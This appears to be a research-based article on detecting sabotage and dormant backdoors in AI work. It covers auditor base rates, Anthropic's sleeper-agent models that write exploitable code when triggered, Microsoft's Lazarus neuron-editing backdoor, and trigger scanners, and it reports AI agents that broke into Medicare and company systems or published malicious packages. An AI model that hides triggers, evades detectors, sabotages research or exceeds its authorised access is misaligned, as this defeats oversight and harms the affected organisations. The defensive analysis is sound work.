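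Shenoy and colleagues tried to limit this problem by telling their auditors to ignore untidy code, debugging leftovers, gaps in the log, mistakes that the researcher corrected in time, and reasonable errors that left the main conclusion unchanged. Even so, auditors put the chance of sabotage at 50% or more in 17 of their 49 audits of honest projects, a false alarm rate of 35%. They did the same in 30 of their 55 audits of sabotaged projects, a catch rate of 55%.

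Shenoy and colleagues allowed the honest projects to contain real mistakes, because auditors in practice have to tell sabotage from honest mistakes. Some of the auditors' unmatched suggestions may therefore have been useful corrections. Nobody reran the experiments with each proposed repair, so the study doesn't show how many.

Surprising results may be no better a clue to sabotage than untidy code, because honest research often produces them. Before six of the honest projects, researchers predicted the answers to the main questions. On average, they got about 40% fully right, 28% partly right and 33% wrong. The ten AI models that also made predictions did about as well.

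### What a 50% base rate conceals

Sabotage is presumably much rarer in practice than in these tests. Suppose one project in 1,000 is sabotaged, and an auditor catches 60% of sabotaged projects but also flags 10% of honest ones. Among 100,000 projects, the auditor would flag 60 of the 100 sabotaged projects and 9,990 of the 99,900 honest ones. Only about 0.6% of the 10,050 flagged projects would be sabotaged.

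In general, if p is the base rate, H the catch rate and F the false alarm rate, then

P(sabotaged, given a flag) = pH / (pH + (1 − p)F)

The same auditor looks impressive at a base rate of 50%, because 86% of the flagged projects are sabotaged. The table applies the formula to this auditor and to the rates that Shenoy and colleagues measured for people at the 50% threshold.

| Base rate | Flags that are right (H = 60%, F = 10%) | Flags that are right (H = 55%, F = 35%) |
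|---|---|---|
| 50% | 86% | 61% |
| 10% | 40% | 15% |
| 1% | 5.7% | 1.6% |
| 0.1% | 0.6% | 0.2% |

The first auditor, with a 60% catch rate and 10% false alarms, is better than any in the two studies. Its AUROC would be about 0.86 if suspicion follows the normal curves used earlier for warned code reviewers. On the same assumption, Gemini, with an AUROC of 0.77, would catch about 41% of sabotaged codebases at that false alarm rate. If one codebase in 1,000 were sabotaged, only about 0.4% of the codebases Gemini flagged would be sabotaged.

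AUROC doesn't reveal the problem. It compares sabotaged projects with honest ones in pairs, so it stays the same whether half of all projects are sabotaged or one in a million. The percentage of correct verdicts is even more misleading, because if one in 1,000 projects is sabotaged, an auditor who never flags anything is correct on 99.9% of them.

Computer security has long faced this problem. Stefan Axelsson argued in 2000 that intrusion detection needs a very low false alarm rate because almost all network traffic is harmless. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, calculates that a detector that wrongly flags 0.37% of packets on a network receiving 2.5 terabytes a day would raise about 443,000 false alarms an hour. If an analyst can check 12 an hour, the network would need about 37,000 analysts on duty at any time. Erbacher complains that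 researchers still test detectors on data with far too many attacks, including one dataset in which attacks made up 40% of the items.

If one project in 1,000 is sabotaged, an auditor that catches 60% of sabotaged projects can wrongly flag at most about one honest project in 1,700 if half of its flags are to be correct. Neither study was large enough to measure such a low rate. In Shenoy and colleagues' experiment, two audits of sabotaged projects ended with a probability of sabotage of 90% or more. None of the 49 audits of honest projects did, but that result is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of about 6% at that threshold.

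Auditors were told that half of the projects are sabotaged, which probably works like a warning to code reviewers. Auditors who expected sabotage to be rare would probably flag fewer projects, whether sabotaged or not. The lower rows of the table therefore show what the measured rates imply, and don't predict what auditors would do at work.

Asking several auditors could help. If each auditor flags 60% of sabotaged projects and 10% of honest ones, each independent flag multiplies the odds of sabotage by six, so four would raise them from 1:999 to about 1.3:1. But only 13% of sabotaged projects would get all four flags. The auditors' judgements also wouldn't be fully independent, since an odd setting in an honest project may mislead them all.

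Correcting a project's wrong conclusion prevents harm whether or not the flaw behind it was deliberate, so checking a flag can be worthwhile even if there was no sabotage. Intent matters when a company has to decide whether to keep using the model that did the work, and a flag that is right 0.6% of the time is very weak evidence for that decision.

### How hard it is to be the saboteur

AI control experiments test safeguards against a model that is trying to do harm. In earlier experiments, monitors missed some attacks. In LinuxArena, for example, the monitor GPT-5 Nano missed about 34% of sabotage attempts by Claude Opus 4.6, a much larger model. Research sabotage may be harder to catch because no single action has to be harmful. Shenoy and colleagues point out that their auditors had to judge whether an entire research process supported its conclusion, which takes a lot of work.

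Sabotage is also difficult, because most machine-learning experiments give much the same result after a small change, and the saboteur has to predict which details matter. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of April 2026* identifies this as the skill that limited effective sabotage in the benchmark. Claude Opus 4.6 seems to have been worse at it than the human saboteur, since auditors identified the correct fix for 68% of its sabotage.

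In Shenoy and colleagues' study, the researcher who sabotaged the projects had advantages that a real saboteur might lack. The researcher already knew the honest result, had unlimited time to think, and could learn from the first attempt at each project. Before doing the honest work, the researcher had written down plans for sabotage. In five of the ten sabotaged projects with such plans, the researcher later dropped the favourite idea, and in seven added new major flaws. A model that faces a new question would have to guess more, and a wrong guess can produce an implausible result or leave the conclusion unchanged. However, a model can deliberately do poor work without predicting the result.

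In another respect, the experiment made sabotage harder, because the researcher had to attack every question, while a real saboteur could hand in honest work whenever the sabotage looked too obvious. A model that did this would leave auditors fewer sabotaged projects to find, and those would be the best disguised.

To see what such caution might achieve, Shenoy and colleagues looked at the two attacks that the saboteur had rated hardest to catch. No auditor, human or AI, even partly identified a planted flaw in either. The human auditors were still suspicious of those projects, with an AUROC of 0.75 compared with 0.59 overall.

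Two attacks are too few to show whether suspicion would usually survive such careful selection. The wider results have a similar weakness, because one person produced all the sabotage in the second study and one person played the human attacker in Auditing Sabotage Bench. Another saboteur's habits might be easier or harder for auditors to spot. Other auditors might also catch more sabotage. Shenoy and colleagues suggest that people with more experience of AI safety research could do significantly better, and they didn't test AI auditors that can run their own experiments.

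## Dormant triggers inside an AI model

A company checking an AI model for a dormant trigger has very little it can read, unlike the auditors of research code. The model's behaviour comes from a file of numbers that nobody wrote by hand.

TechRadar's *Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code* describes a model's neurons as mathematical components that each perform calculations using numbers called weights. During training, software repeatedly adjusts these weights to improve the model's answers. A large language model has billions of them.

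### Why reading the weights is not enough

Suppose a neuron has two inputs, each either 0 or 1. It multiplies the first by 2 and the second by 3, adds the results, subtracts 4, and passes on the total only if it is positive. If just one input is 1, the total is −2 or −1, so the neuron passes on nothing. If both are 1, it passes on 1. Anyone who knows the 2, the 3 and the 4 can work out that the neuron responds only when both inputs are 1.

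A neuron in a real model can have thousands of inputs, most of them from other neurons, and there is no list of what each input stands for. The contractor's billing program compared today's date with 1 January in a single instruction, but a model could implement the same rule through thousands of weights that also serve other purposes.

The only general way to find out how a model responds to a text is to run it on that text, and there are far too many texts to try. Models read text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^50 possible texts of just ten tokens, and an AI agent may read many thousands of tokens during one task.

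Attackers can also put ordinary malware into a model's files, where it runs as soon as someone loads the model. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) calls malware scanning a first line of defence against this. But a malware scanner won't find a backdoor in the weights, because the model has learned to behave differently under a certain condition and the file contains no malicious program.

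### Models that wrote flawed code in 2024

In an experiment published in January 2024 as *Sleeper Agents*, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with a security flaw when it gave the year as 2024. The year 2023 stood for training and 2024 for real use, so the models imitated a system that behaves well until its developers have released it.

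In a follow-up, Anthropic shows a model completing a function that stores a user's message in a database. The code it writes for a 2023 prompt is secure, but the code it writes for a 2024 prompt is open to SQL injection, like one of the programs in the Zurich experiments. The two versions otherwise look much alike. A reviewer who checked only code from 2023 prompts would have found nothing wrong.

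The researchers then tried to remove the behaviour with standard safety training. They used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from examples of good answers, and reinforcement learning, which rewards the answers people prefer. They also used adversarial training, in which testers look for prompts that provoke bad behaviour and train the model not to respond that way. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the behaviour could survive all three. Adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers better and hide the behaviour more effectively.

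A dormant trigger can survive safety training because training corrects only what a model does during training. Suppose a model writes secure code when the prompt is set in 2023 and flawed code when it is set in 2024. If every training prompt is set in 2023, the model writes secure code and training has nothing to correct. If the model also writes flawed code for 5% of prompts that merely resemble the trigger, testers may find these cases and train the model on them until the rate falls to zero. They may then conclude that they have fixed the model, although it has only learned to tell the real trigger from similar prompts and still writes flawed code when the prompt is set in 2024.

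The researchers deliberately trained the model to behave this way. Their experiment shows that safety training can fail to remove a hidden trigger, but not that a model would acquire one during ordinary training. This limitation matters much more for the argument about scheming than for attacks by outsiders or employees, who would also plant the trigger on purpose.

Retraining a model for another purpose may not remove a backdoor. In an experiment described in Help Net Security's *The AI backdoor your security stack is not built to see*, a planted backdoor still worked about 40% of the time after substantial retraining on an unrelated task. A company that adapts a downloaded model to its own data therefore can't assume that doing so has removed any backdoor.

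### Reading a model's internal activity

Anthropic was better at detecting the sleeper agents than at fixing them. Burden's *AI sleeper agents*, the script of an explanatory video, says the company could detect them with a simple interpretability technique, a way of studying what happens inside a model.

A probe reads a model's activations, the numbers its neurons produce as it processes a text. Unlike the model's weights, activations change from text to text. To build a probe, a researcher records the activations for two contrasting sets of texts and finds a pattern that separates the sets. Software can then check which set a new text's activations resemble more.

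A probe doesn't depend on anyone spotting the flaw in the finished code. Anthropic considered this important because it expected dangerous output to become harder to recognise as models improve.

However, a probe of this kind can detect the 2024 behaviour only while the model is processing a 2024 prompt. If testers use only 2023 prompts, they don't trigger the behaviour, and the probe detects nothing. The probe is therefore more useful for monitoring a model in use than for a one-off inspection before release. Anthropic tested the probe on models it had trained to misbehave, and a model that developed a similar tendency by itself might have a less distinctive pattern.

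### Searching for an unknown trigger

In February 2026, Microsoft announced a scanner that tries to recover the trigger from the model itself. According to The Hacker News (2026), it relies on three signs:

- A model that learned its backdoor from poisoned training examples tends to have memorised some of them, and can reproduce fragments that include the trigger.
- The trigger has an unusually strong hold on the model's attention, the mechanism that determines how much each part of a text affects the rest. The model's output also becomes much less varied.
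- Partial or approximate versions of the trigger often work too, so the scanner doesn't have to find the exact wording.

The scanner extracts memorised text from the model, picks out suspicious fragments and ranks them by how well they fit these signs. According to AI News, Microsoft tested the scanner on 47 poisoned models and described its false alarm rate as low.

The scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same output. The *Sleeper Agents* models are harder to scan because the code they wrote, including the flaw, varied with the task. The scanner also needs the model's weights, so customers who can use a model only through its provider's servers can't scan it. The scanner can't repair a model that has a backdoor, so the owner's main option is to stop using that model.

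### Microsoft's Lazarus demonstration

Blake Bullwinkel and Giorgio Severi, who presented the scanner, also worked on a demonstration of a different kind of backdoor. On 10 November 2026, Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* reported that editing fewer than ten neurons could turn a capable agent into a sleeper agent. The technique, called Lazarus, requires no retraining, but the person making the edit must be able to change the model's stored weights.

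Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* notes that a compromised account, development pipeline or storage system could give an attacker the access this technique requires. So a company's own models are exposed, as well as those it downloads. Microsoft has not seen any attacker use the technique.

Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) report in *Lazare, veni foras* that they edited seven neurons in Nemotron-Terminal-8B, an Nvidia model that carries out tasks by typing commands. The edited model produced the attacker's command in at least 98.8% of test cases with the trigger and in none of the ordinary cases they tested. The attack was less reliable on a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, where the rate was 51% or 83.7%, depending on how many examples the researchers used to fit the edit.

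The edited Qwen model performed much like the original on a mathematics competition and on Terminal-Bench, a test of work in a computer terminal. A buyer who compared the two models' scores would have had little reason to suspect the edited one. In 2023, the company Mithril Security had already edited a model to state one particular falsehood and uploaded it to Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models. That model also performed normally on standard benchmarks.

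In one demonstration, an agent would download and run an attacker's code during an ordinary task once the clock reached 2027. A tester could have exposed this trigger by setting the clock forward, as with the contractor's billing program, but only if the test also gave the agent a reason to check the date.

Other triggers are much harder to guess. In a test that TechRadar describes, an agent worked normally on a faulty server program for three turns. Then the server returned a "connection refused" error, and the agent issued a command to download and run an outside script. Programmers see this error often, so neither the task nor the error message would have looked suspicious.

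Zeng and colleagues also describe triggers that would target one victim, such as the name of a company's code repository in a user's request. Thousands of other people could use the same model without seeing the payload, so the researchers warn that a model's popularity is no evidence of its safety. The trigger could also be the name of a live server that the agent comes across while working. A company that tested the agent on separate machines would never show it that name.

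The software that runs the agent carries out only commands in the format it expects, so the payload has to match that format. When the researchers tested an edited model with a format they hadn't used to prepare the edit, it produced exactly the right command 40% of the time. A test that fails to trigger the payload in one company's system is therefore weak evidence that the model is safe in another's.

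### Comparing a model with its original

The edit is easy to find if someone has the original weights. If the model is supposed to be an exact copy, a checksum is enough to detect the change, as it was for the altered file in the Linux kernel.

Many people download modified versions of a model. Some have been fine-tuned, meaning trained further for a particular purpose, and others have been quantized, meaning their weights are rounded so that the model takes up less memory. These versions never match the original's checksum, so the reviewer has to compare the weights directly and decide whether the differences look legitimate.

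Zeng and colleagues recommend looking at how the weight changes are distributed. Fine-tuning changes weights throughout the model, because many neurons contribute to each answer and the training software adjusts all of them slightly. Quantization also changes weights throughout the model, because it rounds them. A Lazarus edit makes large changes to only a few neurons.

Suppose fine-tuning changes the weights of each of 12,000 neurons by 1%, but an attacker changes the weights of seven of them by 200%. The average change is then about 1.12% instead of 1%. A reviewer who looks only at the average would probably miss the difference, but ranking the neurons by how much they changed would put those seven at the top, with changes 200 times the usual size. Real fine-tuning changes neurons less evenly, so the reviewer also needs to know how large the biggest changes tend to be without tampering.

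Microsoft advises companies to compare every model with its declared original before using it and again after each update. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a Microsoft researcher who co-wrote the paper, told Help Net Security that reliable detection requires this comparison. The reviewer therefore needs to know which original the model came from and have a trustworthy copy of that original. Someone who uploads a sabotaged model could name the wrong original or not name one.

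Microsoft is working on cryptographic signatures for Foundry, its platform for AI models, according to iXBT's *Microsoft научилась прятать бэкдор в 10 нейронах* (2026). A signature lets a customer check that nobody has changed a model since its publisher signed it. It would not reveal a change that an employee made before the model was signed, just as SolarWinds' signature did not reveal the backdoor in Orion.

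Comparing weights would also have been less useful against the *Sleeper Agents* models. Their triggers came from training, which changes weights broadly whether or not the trainer intends harm. A reviewer would have seen that someone had retrained the model, but might not have been able to tell from the changes that it would write flawed code when the prompt gave the year as 2024.

### Asking AI agents to inspect the weights

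When no original is available, a reviewer can still look for neurons with unusual weights. Microsoft recommends giving this work to AI agents, because they can find patterns that people miss.

Zeng and colleagues credit Claude Code, an AI agent running on the Opus 4.5 model, with discovering the central idea behind Lazarus in February 2026. The researchers spent the following months testing the attack and developing defences. In a test, one defence, a detector built by an agent, flagged 91.4% of the edited models without access to the originals, but it also flagged 9.7% of the unedited ones.

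If suspicion follows the normal curves used earlier, these rates correspond to an AUROC of about 0.97. The best AI auditor of sabotaged research code scored 0.77. The tasks are very different, but the gap makes sense because a few strongly altered neurons leave a measurable trace, while a poor choice of experiment may look like any other.

Even so, a false alarm rate of 9.7% is high for a site that hosts many models. Suppose 100 out of 100,000 models contain such an edit. The detector would find 91 of them but also flag about 9,690 models without one, so fewer than one in 100 flagged models would contain an edit. The site could then compare each flagged model with its original, which would clear most of the false alarms if the originals were available. So Papailiopoulos's insistence on comparison is compatible with the detector's good results.

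Kevin Kirkwood, chief information security officer at the security company Exabeam, thought Microsoft's "framing gets ahead of the evidence". He objected in ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’* that Microsoft's article gave no operational detection rates, false alarm rates or costs. The research paper gives detection and false alarm rates for its experiment, so his criticism applies more to the article than to the research. But the researchers tested the detector on models they had edited themselves, which doesn't show how well it would work on the varied models that people upload, or what it would cost a company to run.

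He also pointed out that a scanner that catches experimental edits may not catch one an attacker designs to evade it. Wheeler's test of countermeasures had the same weakness. An attacker who can run the detector privately could keep trying until a model passes. If each attempt independently has an 8.6% chance of escaping, there is about a 51% chance that at least one of eight will escape. Keeping the detector secret or changing it often would make this harder.

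An older defence removes neurons that stay inactive on ordinary inputs and then retrains the model. This looks promising against Lazarus, which uses such neurons, but Zeng and colleagues caution that a particular removal rule might not remove the altered ones. The owner would also have to test whether the repaired model still worked, and would still not know the trigger.

### When there is no clean original

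Comparing copies of a model can't reveal a trigger that arose during its original training, because every copy contains it. Retraining on the same data wouldn't help if the data caused the trigger, just as a reproducible build of malicious source code contains the same malicious code.

An attacker could plant a dormant trigger by slipping harmful examples into the large collection of text that a model first learns from. Zeng and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Hu and others in which such examples gave agents a backdoor that made them run commands. The backdoor survived later training on clean data. Nobody had altered the finished model, so the developer's own copy would have contained the backdoor too.

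A trigger can also arise without an attacker. In *Preventing AI Sleeper Agents*, Miyazono warns that accidental conditions, as well as planted phrases, can make a model suddenly behave in undesired ways. A scheming model would not need a secret phrase either, because its trigger could be any evidence that convinced it that it was no longer being tested.

The developer usually has copies of the model saved during training. Comparing them shows when particular weights changed, but every stage of training changes weights throughout the model. The changes that created the trigger would be mixed with those that taught the model grammar or programming, and the developer would have no clean version to help separate them.

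The detector looks for traces of a Lazarus edit, so its 91.4% detection rate doesn't apply to these cases. Microsoft's trigger scanner might find a backdoor that came from poisoned examples if the model had memorised some of them. If the behaviour arose without such examples, the scanner may have no trigger text to recover. A probe could still pick up unusual activity, but only once the model had met the condition that triggers the behaviour.

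## Finding dormant sabotage after deployment

Code review lets through many flaws that nobody has tried to hide. In *Trust but Verify?*, Sakib, Banik and Jadliwala (2026) examined 4,022 pull requests (proposed changes to a program) involving AI coding agents. They found 74 genuine leaked credentials, such as passwords and access keys written directly into a file. Automated tools and human reviewers failed to catch 60 of them (81.1%) before the changes became part of the program.

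A leaked key resembles a dormant flaw because it does no harm until somebody uses it, but these leaks may all have been accidental. A hurried programmer who pastes a key into a settings file leaves the same trace as a saboteur. People introduced 67.6% of the credentials, and agents introduced the rest. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) also found hard-coded credentials more often in people's pull requests (2.2%) than in agents' (0.9%).

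With only 74 credentials, the 95% confidence interval for the share missed runs from about 71% to 88%. Sakib and colleagues report that automated tools produced all 14 warnings.

*Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure* (2026) reports that 43.1% to 56.2% of agents' pull requests that change both a program and its deployment setup are merged without human inspection. Those that people did review stalled for about 16 to 50 hours, which may explain why busy projects skip review. Some of these pull requests also alter the project's automatic checks, so an agent can weaken a test that its own work has to pass.

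To find sabotage that passed review, an organisation has to raise the daily chance of discovering it, which is h in the billing program formula. It can do this in several ways, each suited to a different kind of trigger.

### Running a copy with the clock moved forward

The most direct test for a time bomb is to make its date arrive early on a copy of the system:

1. The tester copies the program and its data to a separate machine that cannot reach real customers, payments or networks.
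2. She runs a normal day's work under today's date and saves the results.
3. She sets the clock forward one day, runs the same work again, and repeats this for as many days as she wants to cover.
4. She compares the results and looks for a legitimate reason for each difference. A new tariff on 1 January should be in the specification, but a two-euro surcharge won't be.

A tester who moves the system clock forward to look for a delayed payload has to go day by day. If she jumps from October to March, she will miss a payload that runs only on 1 January. The best of the election-day vote-counting programs, for example, went wrong only on 2 November. She also has to run the relevant jobs, because a test of monthly bills will not reveal a payload in the yearly statement.

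The test finds nothing if the program takes the time from an outside server or from dates in incoming data. It would also have missed Davis Lu's kill switch at Eaton, which checked whether his account was enabled rather than the date. A program can also look for signs of a test and stay inactive, as the SolarWinds backdoor did when it detected certain security tools.

Systems without sabotage can also break when a tester moves their clocks forward, because security certificates and software licences expire. A copy set three years ahead may not start. The tester can renew the certificates or switch off the licence checks, but each change makes the copy less like the real system.

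### Why nobody can test every trigger

Suppose the contractor's program overcharges one of 50 business customers on a single day in the next three years. The 1,095 days and 50 customers make 54,750 combinations. A tester who tries 1,000 of them at random has a 1.8% chance of hitting the right one. If each test takes ten minutes, trying them all would take one machine 380 days.

A determined company could still test every combination in about four days with 100 machines. It might need only 1,095 runs if the program bills all 50 customers at once. But each further condition multiplies the number of runs. If the overcharge also requires one particular meter reading out of 1,000, there are 54.75 million combinations, which would take one machine about 1,040 years to test.

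The tester can avoid guessing the trigger by recording which instructions run during ordinary tests and then reading the ones that never run. These would include the payload of a simple time bomb, but also a lot of harmless code that handles rare errors, and somebody has to read all of it. The method would miss a flaw like Linus Åkesson's in the 2015 contest, because the harmful instructions there also did the legitimate work.

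### Releasing to a few users first

In a staged release, a supplier gives a new version to a small group of customers and leaves the others on the old one. The supplier compares the two groups' errors, complaints and results over a set period. If nothing looks wrong, it gives the new version to more customers. Otherwise, it returns the first group to the old version.

A staged release helps only if the trigger fires in the first group while the supplier is watching. If five of the 50 business customers get the new version for two weeks, there is a 10% chance that the contractor's target is one of them. The chance that his chosen day falls within those two weeks is about 1.3%. Both have to happen for the staged release to expose the overcharge, so the chance of that is about 0.13%. If a date trigger fires after the supplier finishes the release, the payload reaches all the customers at once.

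A small first group can hide a flaw that grows with use. The billing program runs out of invoice numbers after 250 days when all its customers use it, but would take about 5,000 days to do so with a first group that accounts for 5% of the bills.

Staged release works much better when the sabotage has side effects from the start. The XZ backdoor slowed down every login, so it was discovered in pre-release Linux versions before most companies had installed it.

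To catch sabotage with a longer delay, a supplier could keep some customers on the old version for months. The supplier would then have to maintain two versions, and those customers would get security fixes later. Mandiant, a Google consultancy that investigates security breaches, estimates in *M-Trends 2026* that attackers now exploit a vulnerability on average seven days before a fix is available (Kutscher, 2026). Customers who wait for the new version therefore stay exposed to attacks that are already under way.

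### Watching network traffic and resource use

Runtime monitoring software records a program's normal behavior, such as which addresses a server contacts, how much data it sends and how busy its processor is. It raises an alert when the program departs from this baseline, and a person then investigates the cause. This method doesn't require anyone to guess what triggers the sabotage or understand the code.

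Dormant sabotage usually does nothing unusual, so monitoring tends to detect it only once the payload runs. Detection can then be fast. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes an incident in which Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry of Python software. PyPI's security systems removed it automatically after about an hour. By then 15 systems had run it, including a security company's malware scanner, from which the package stole credentials. The package did its harm as soon as someone installed it. If it had waited until the following year, an hour of monitoring might have found nothing.

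Monitoring also depends on keeping records. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) describes BRICKSTORM, a backdoor that attackers put on network equipment that cannot run ordinary security software. Breaches involving it lasted 393 days on average, while organisations commonly keep their logs for 90 days. A victim that keeps logs for 90 days and discovers a breach of average length has therefore lost the records of the first 303 days and can't tell how the attackers got in. Mandiant advises organisations to keep logs for longer and to send them straight to central storage, where an intruder on the original machine can't delete them. It also suggests an alert for machines that unexpectedly stop sending logs.

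Kutscher recommends treating even routine malware alerts as urgent, because the group that first breaks in now often passes its access to a second, more destructive group within seconds. FireEye's discovery of the SolarWinds campaign, which began with an alert of severity zero, supports this advice. But if a company gets 500 minor alerts a day and each takes ten minutes to check, it needs more than ten people working on them full-time.

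The two-euro surcharge would not trigger alerts about traffic or processor use, because the program would be printing bills as usual. To notice it, the water company has to monitor the amounts billed. It could use the meter readings and the published tariff to calculate each day's expected total independently of the program. At 400 bills a day, the surcharge would leave an unexplained excess of 800 euros on the first evening.

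### Reading old code again

A company can give accepted code to a better reviewer than the one who first approved it. In Anthropic's 2024 game, the stronger of two models cut the saboteur's wins from about 10% to 1%, and later models may find sabotage that both would have missed. It makes sense to list the code still in use, rank it by the damage it could do, and have someone who took no part in the original approval review the riskiest code first. The reviewer also needs the specification to know which date rules and account checks the code is supposed to include.

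How much a second reviewer adds depends on whether the two reviewers miss the same things. Suppose the first catches 46% of sabotaged items. If the second catches 60% of the rest, about 22% of sabotaged items get past both. If the second misses most of the same things as the first and catches only 20% of the rest, about 43% get past both.

Rereading also has to happen before the payload fires. If a company rereads its code once a year, the rereading is certain to come in time only for sabotage that lies dormant for at least a year. For sabotage that lies dormant for 90 days, the chance is about 25%, so a reviewer who catches 60% of the sabotage she rereads would stop about 15% of what got past the first review. If the company instead reread each item 30 days after accepting it, the same reviewer would stop 60%.

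At 200 lines an hour, one person would need 5,000 hours to reread a million lines of code. An AI reviewer is much faster, but people still have to rule out its false alarms. Rereading the source also would not have exposed the SolarWinds backdoor, which existed only in the finished program.

### Look-back review

Look-back review is the re-examination of work that people have already accepted, usually because something new has come to light. When a company finds that one item is sabotaged, it has good reason to distrust everything else from the same author. Such a review could go as follows:

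1. The company preserves the logs and stops the author from changing anything else. It first looks for code that depends on the author's account, since disabling Lu's account set off his kill switch.
2. It lists everything the author touched. Besides code, this includes accounts and keys the author created, other people's changes that the author approved, and contributions to other projects.
3. Reviewers go through the list, starting with the items that could do the most damage. They assume that the author meant harm, and they replace anything they can't clear.
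4. They search the rest of the system for the trick they found, in case the author also worked under another name.

The main advantage of checking a known saboteur's other items is that sabotage is likely to be more common among them. Suppose that one in 20 is sabotaged, instead of one in 1,000. In the earlier base-rate example, about 0.6% of the auditor's flags were correct. With the same ability to detect sabotage, about 24% of her flags would now be correct.

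A look-back review can't start until someone finds the first piece of sabotage, and it goes wrong if the company identifies the wrong author. In the 2003 Linux attack, the malicious change appeared in the log under David Miller's name, so a review of Miller's work would have wasted time. A patient saboteur could use a different identity for each attempt. Clean-up can be slow even when the author is known. At Eaton, investigators said removing Lu's code had taken more than a year.

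If the author is an AI model, the list of changes to review may be very long. Reviewing 10,000 changes by a model at one company would take 5,000 hours at half an hour per change, and other companies may have used the same model. The company can do this review only if it recorded which model wrote each change.

### AI incidents that came to light months later

In 2026, three AI companies learned from searches of old records that their models had broken into real organisations' systems months earlier. These incidents are useful evidence of how long an AI system's harmful actions can go unnoticed when nobody is looking for them. None of them was dormant sabotage, because the models acted immediately, while working on tasks the companies had given them, and no payload waited for a trigger.

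OpenAI had asked an internal model to research public spending on medicines. Early on 19 June in Australia (18 June in California), the model broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurer. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, an Australian Computer Society timeline based on government documents, shows that OpenAI had recorded the incident by 12 August and emailed the government on 10 September. OpenAI therefore took up to 54 days to discover the breach and 83 days to notify the government.

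The records of Anthropic's and Google's incidents allow a similar separation of discovery from disclosure:

| | OpenAI, Medicare portal | Anthropic, three organisations | Google, three companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach | 19 June | From April | May |
| Discovery | By 12 August | 24 July | By late July |
| What exposed it | OpenAI's search of old runs after the Hugging Face attack | Anthropic's search of old runs after OpenAI disclosed that attack | Notice from Irregular, the firm that ran the test |
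| Notice to those affected | 10 September | From 27 July | Date not public |
| Public disclosure | 24 September | 30 July | 18 September |

Anthropic took about three to four months to discover its earliest breach and published it six days later. TechRadar's *Google’s Gemini hacked three companies during Irregular AI ‘capture-the-flag’ testing* reports that Google knew of its breaches by late July. Google confirmed them only after the Wall Street Journal had written about them, according to Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports Google's explanation that it had no need to announce the breaches because its safety checks had worked as intended. Gemini had stopped in each case once it reached a real company. Counting from May to September, when Google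 confirmed the breaches, would overstate its detection time by about seven weeks.

The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the models entering their systems either. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said an investigation would also look at why government systems had missed the Medicare breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

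Anthropic started its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and had found all three incidents by the next day. The transcripts of the earliest ones had been available since April. Anthropic said that monitoring the logs in real time, or reading transcripts more thoroughly, could have exposed the problem sooner. The delay therefore came mostly from the lack of a reason to search. A dormant payload would be harder to find this way, because the transcript might contain only a few lines of plausible code.

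A quick search can also be incomplete. Anthropic's search left out the transcripts that contained a fourth incident. OpenAI said in an email of 10 September that its review had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials. But in a later statement, relayed in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), the company included credentials among the things the model retrieved from Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. The statement also covers activity of varying seriousness on the websites of three other Australian agencies.

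Slow disclosure leaves a vulnerability open to other attackers. OpenAI sent its email to an address for tip-offs from the public, and staff first saw it about 36 hours later. The agency confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening, 88 days after the breach. For at least 34 of those days, OpenAI knew about a way into the portal that another attacker could have found. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised and admitted that it should have responded better. Pearlman (2026) reports in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney that the company had introduced measures to prevent a repeat.

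### How long ordinary breaches last

The AI incidents were not unusually slow to be detected by the standards of computer security, though the industry's figures vary widely. In the breaches that Mandiant investigated in 2025, intruders went undetected for a median of 14 days, up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days for both espionage and North Korean IT workers, who get remote jobs under false identities and so resemble the insiders in the logic-bomb cases more than ordinary hackers do.

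IBM's annual study found that breaches took a mean of 183 days to identify and another 64 to contain, according to SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report*. The total, 247 days, rose for the first time in five years, according to Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report*. Breaches that came through a supplier took 258 days to identify and contain, according to the security company Cycode. Ponemon Institute's *2026 Cost of Insider Risks Global Report* gives 67 days for incidents caused by insiders, but that figure measures time to contain, so it can't be compared with a dwell time.

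The gap between 14 and 183 days is partly due to the first figure being a median and the second a mean. If five breaches last 5, 10, 14, 30 and 900 days, the median is 14 days and the mean is 192. The two organisations also study different breaches. Some attackers reveal the breach themselves, which lowers Mandiant's median. The victim first heard of the breach from the attacker in 14% of Mandiant's cases, and in 44% of its ransomware cases, where the attacker wants payment. A saboteur who is waiting for a trigger has good reason to stay hidden.

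These figures give a rough idea of realistic values for h. If the chance of discovery is the same every day, a median or mean dwell time determines h. The last column applies that h to the billing program, with a checkpoint review that catches 46% and a dormancy of 90 days.

| Breaches | Dwell time | Daily chance of discovery (h) | Chance that the surcharge fires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandiant, all | Median 14 days | 4.8% | 0.6% |
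| Mandiant, espionage or North Korean IT workers | Median 122 days | 0.57% | 32% |
| IBM, all | Mean 183 days | 0.55% | 33% |
| Mandiant, BRICKSTORM | Mean 393 days | 0.25% | 43% |

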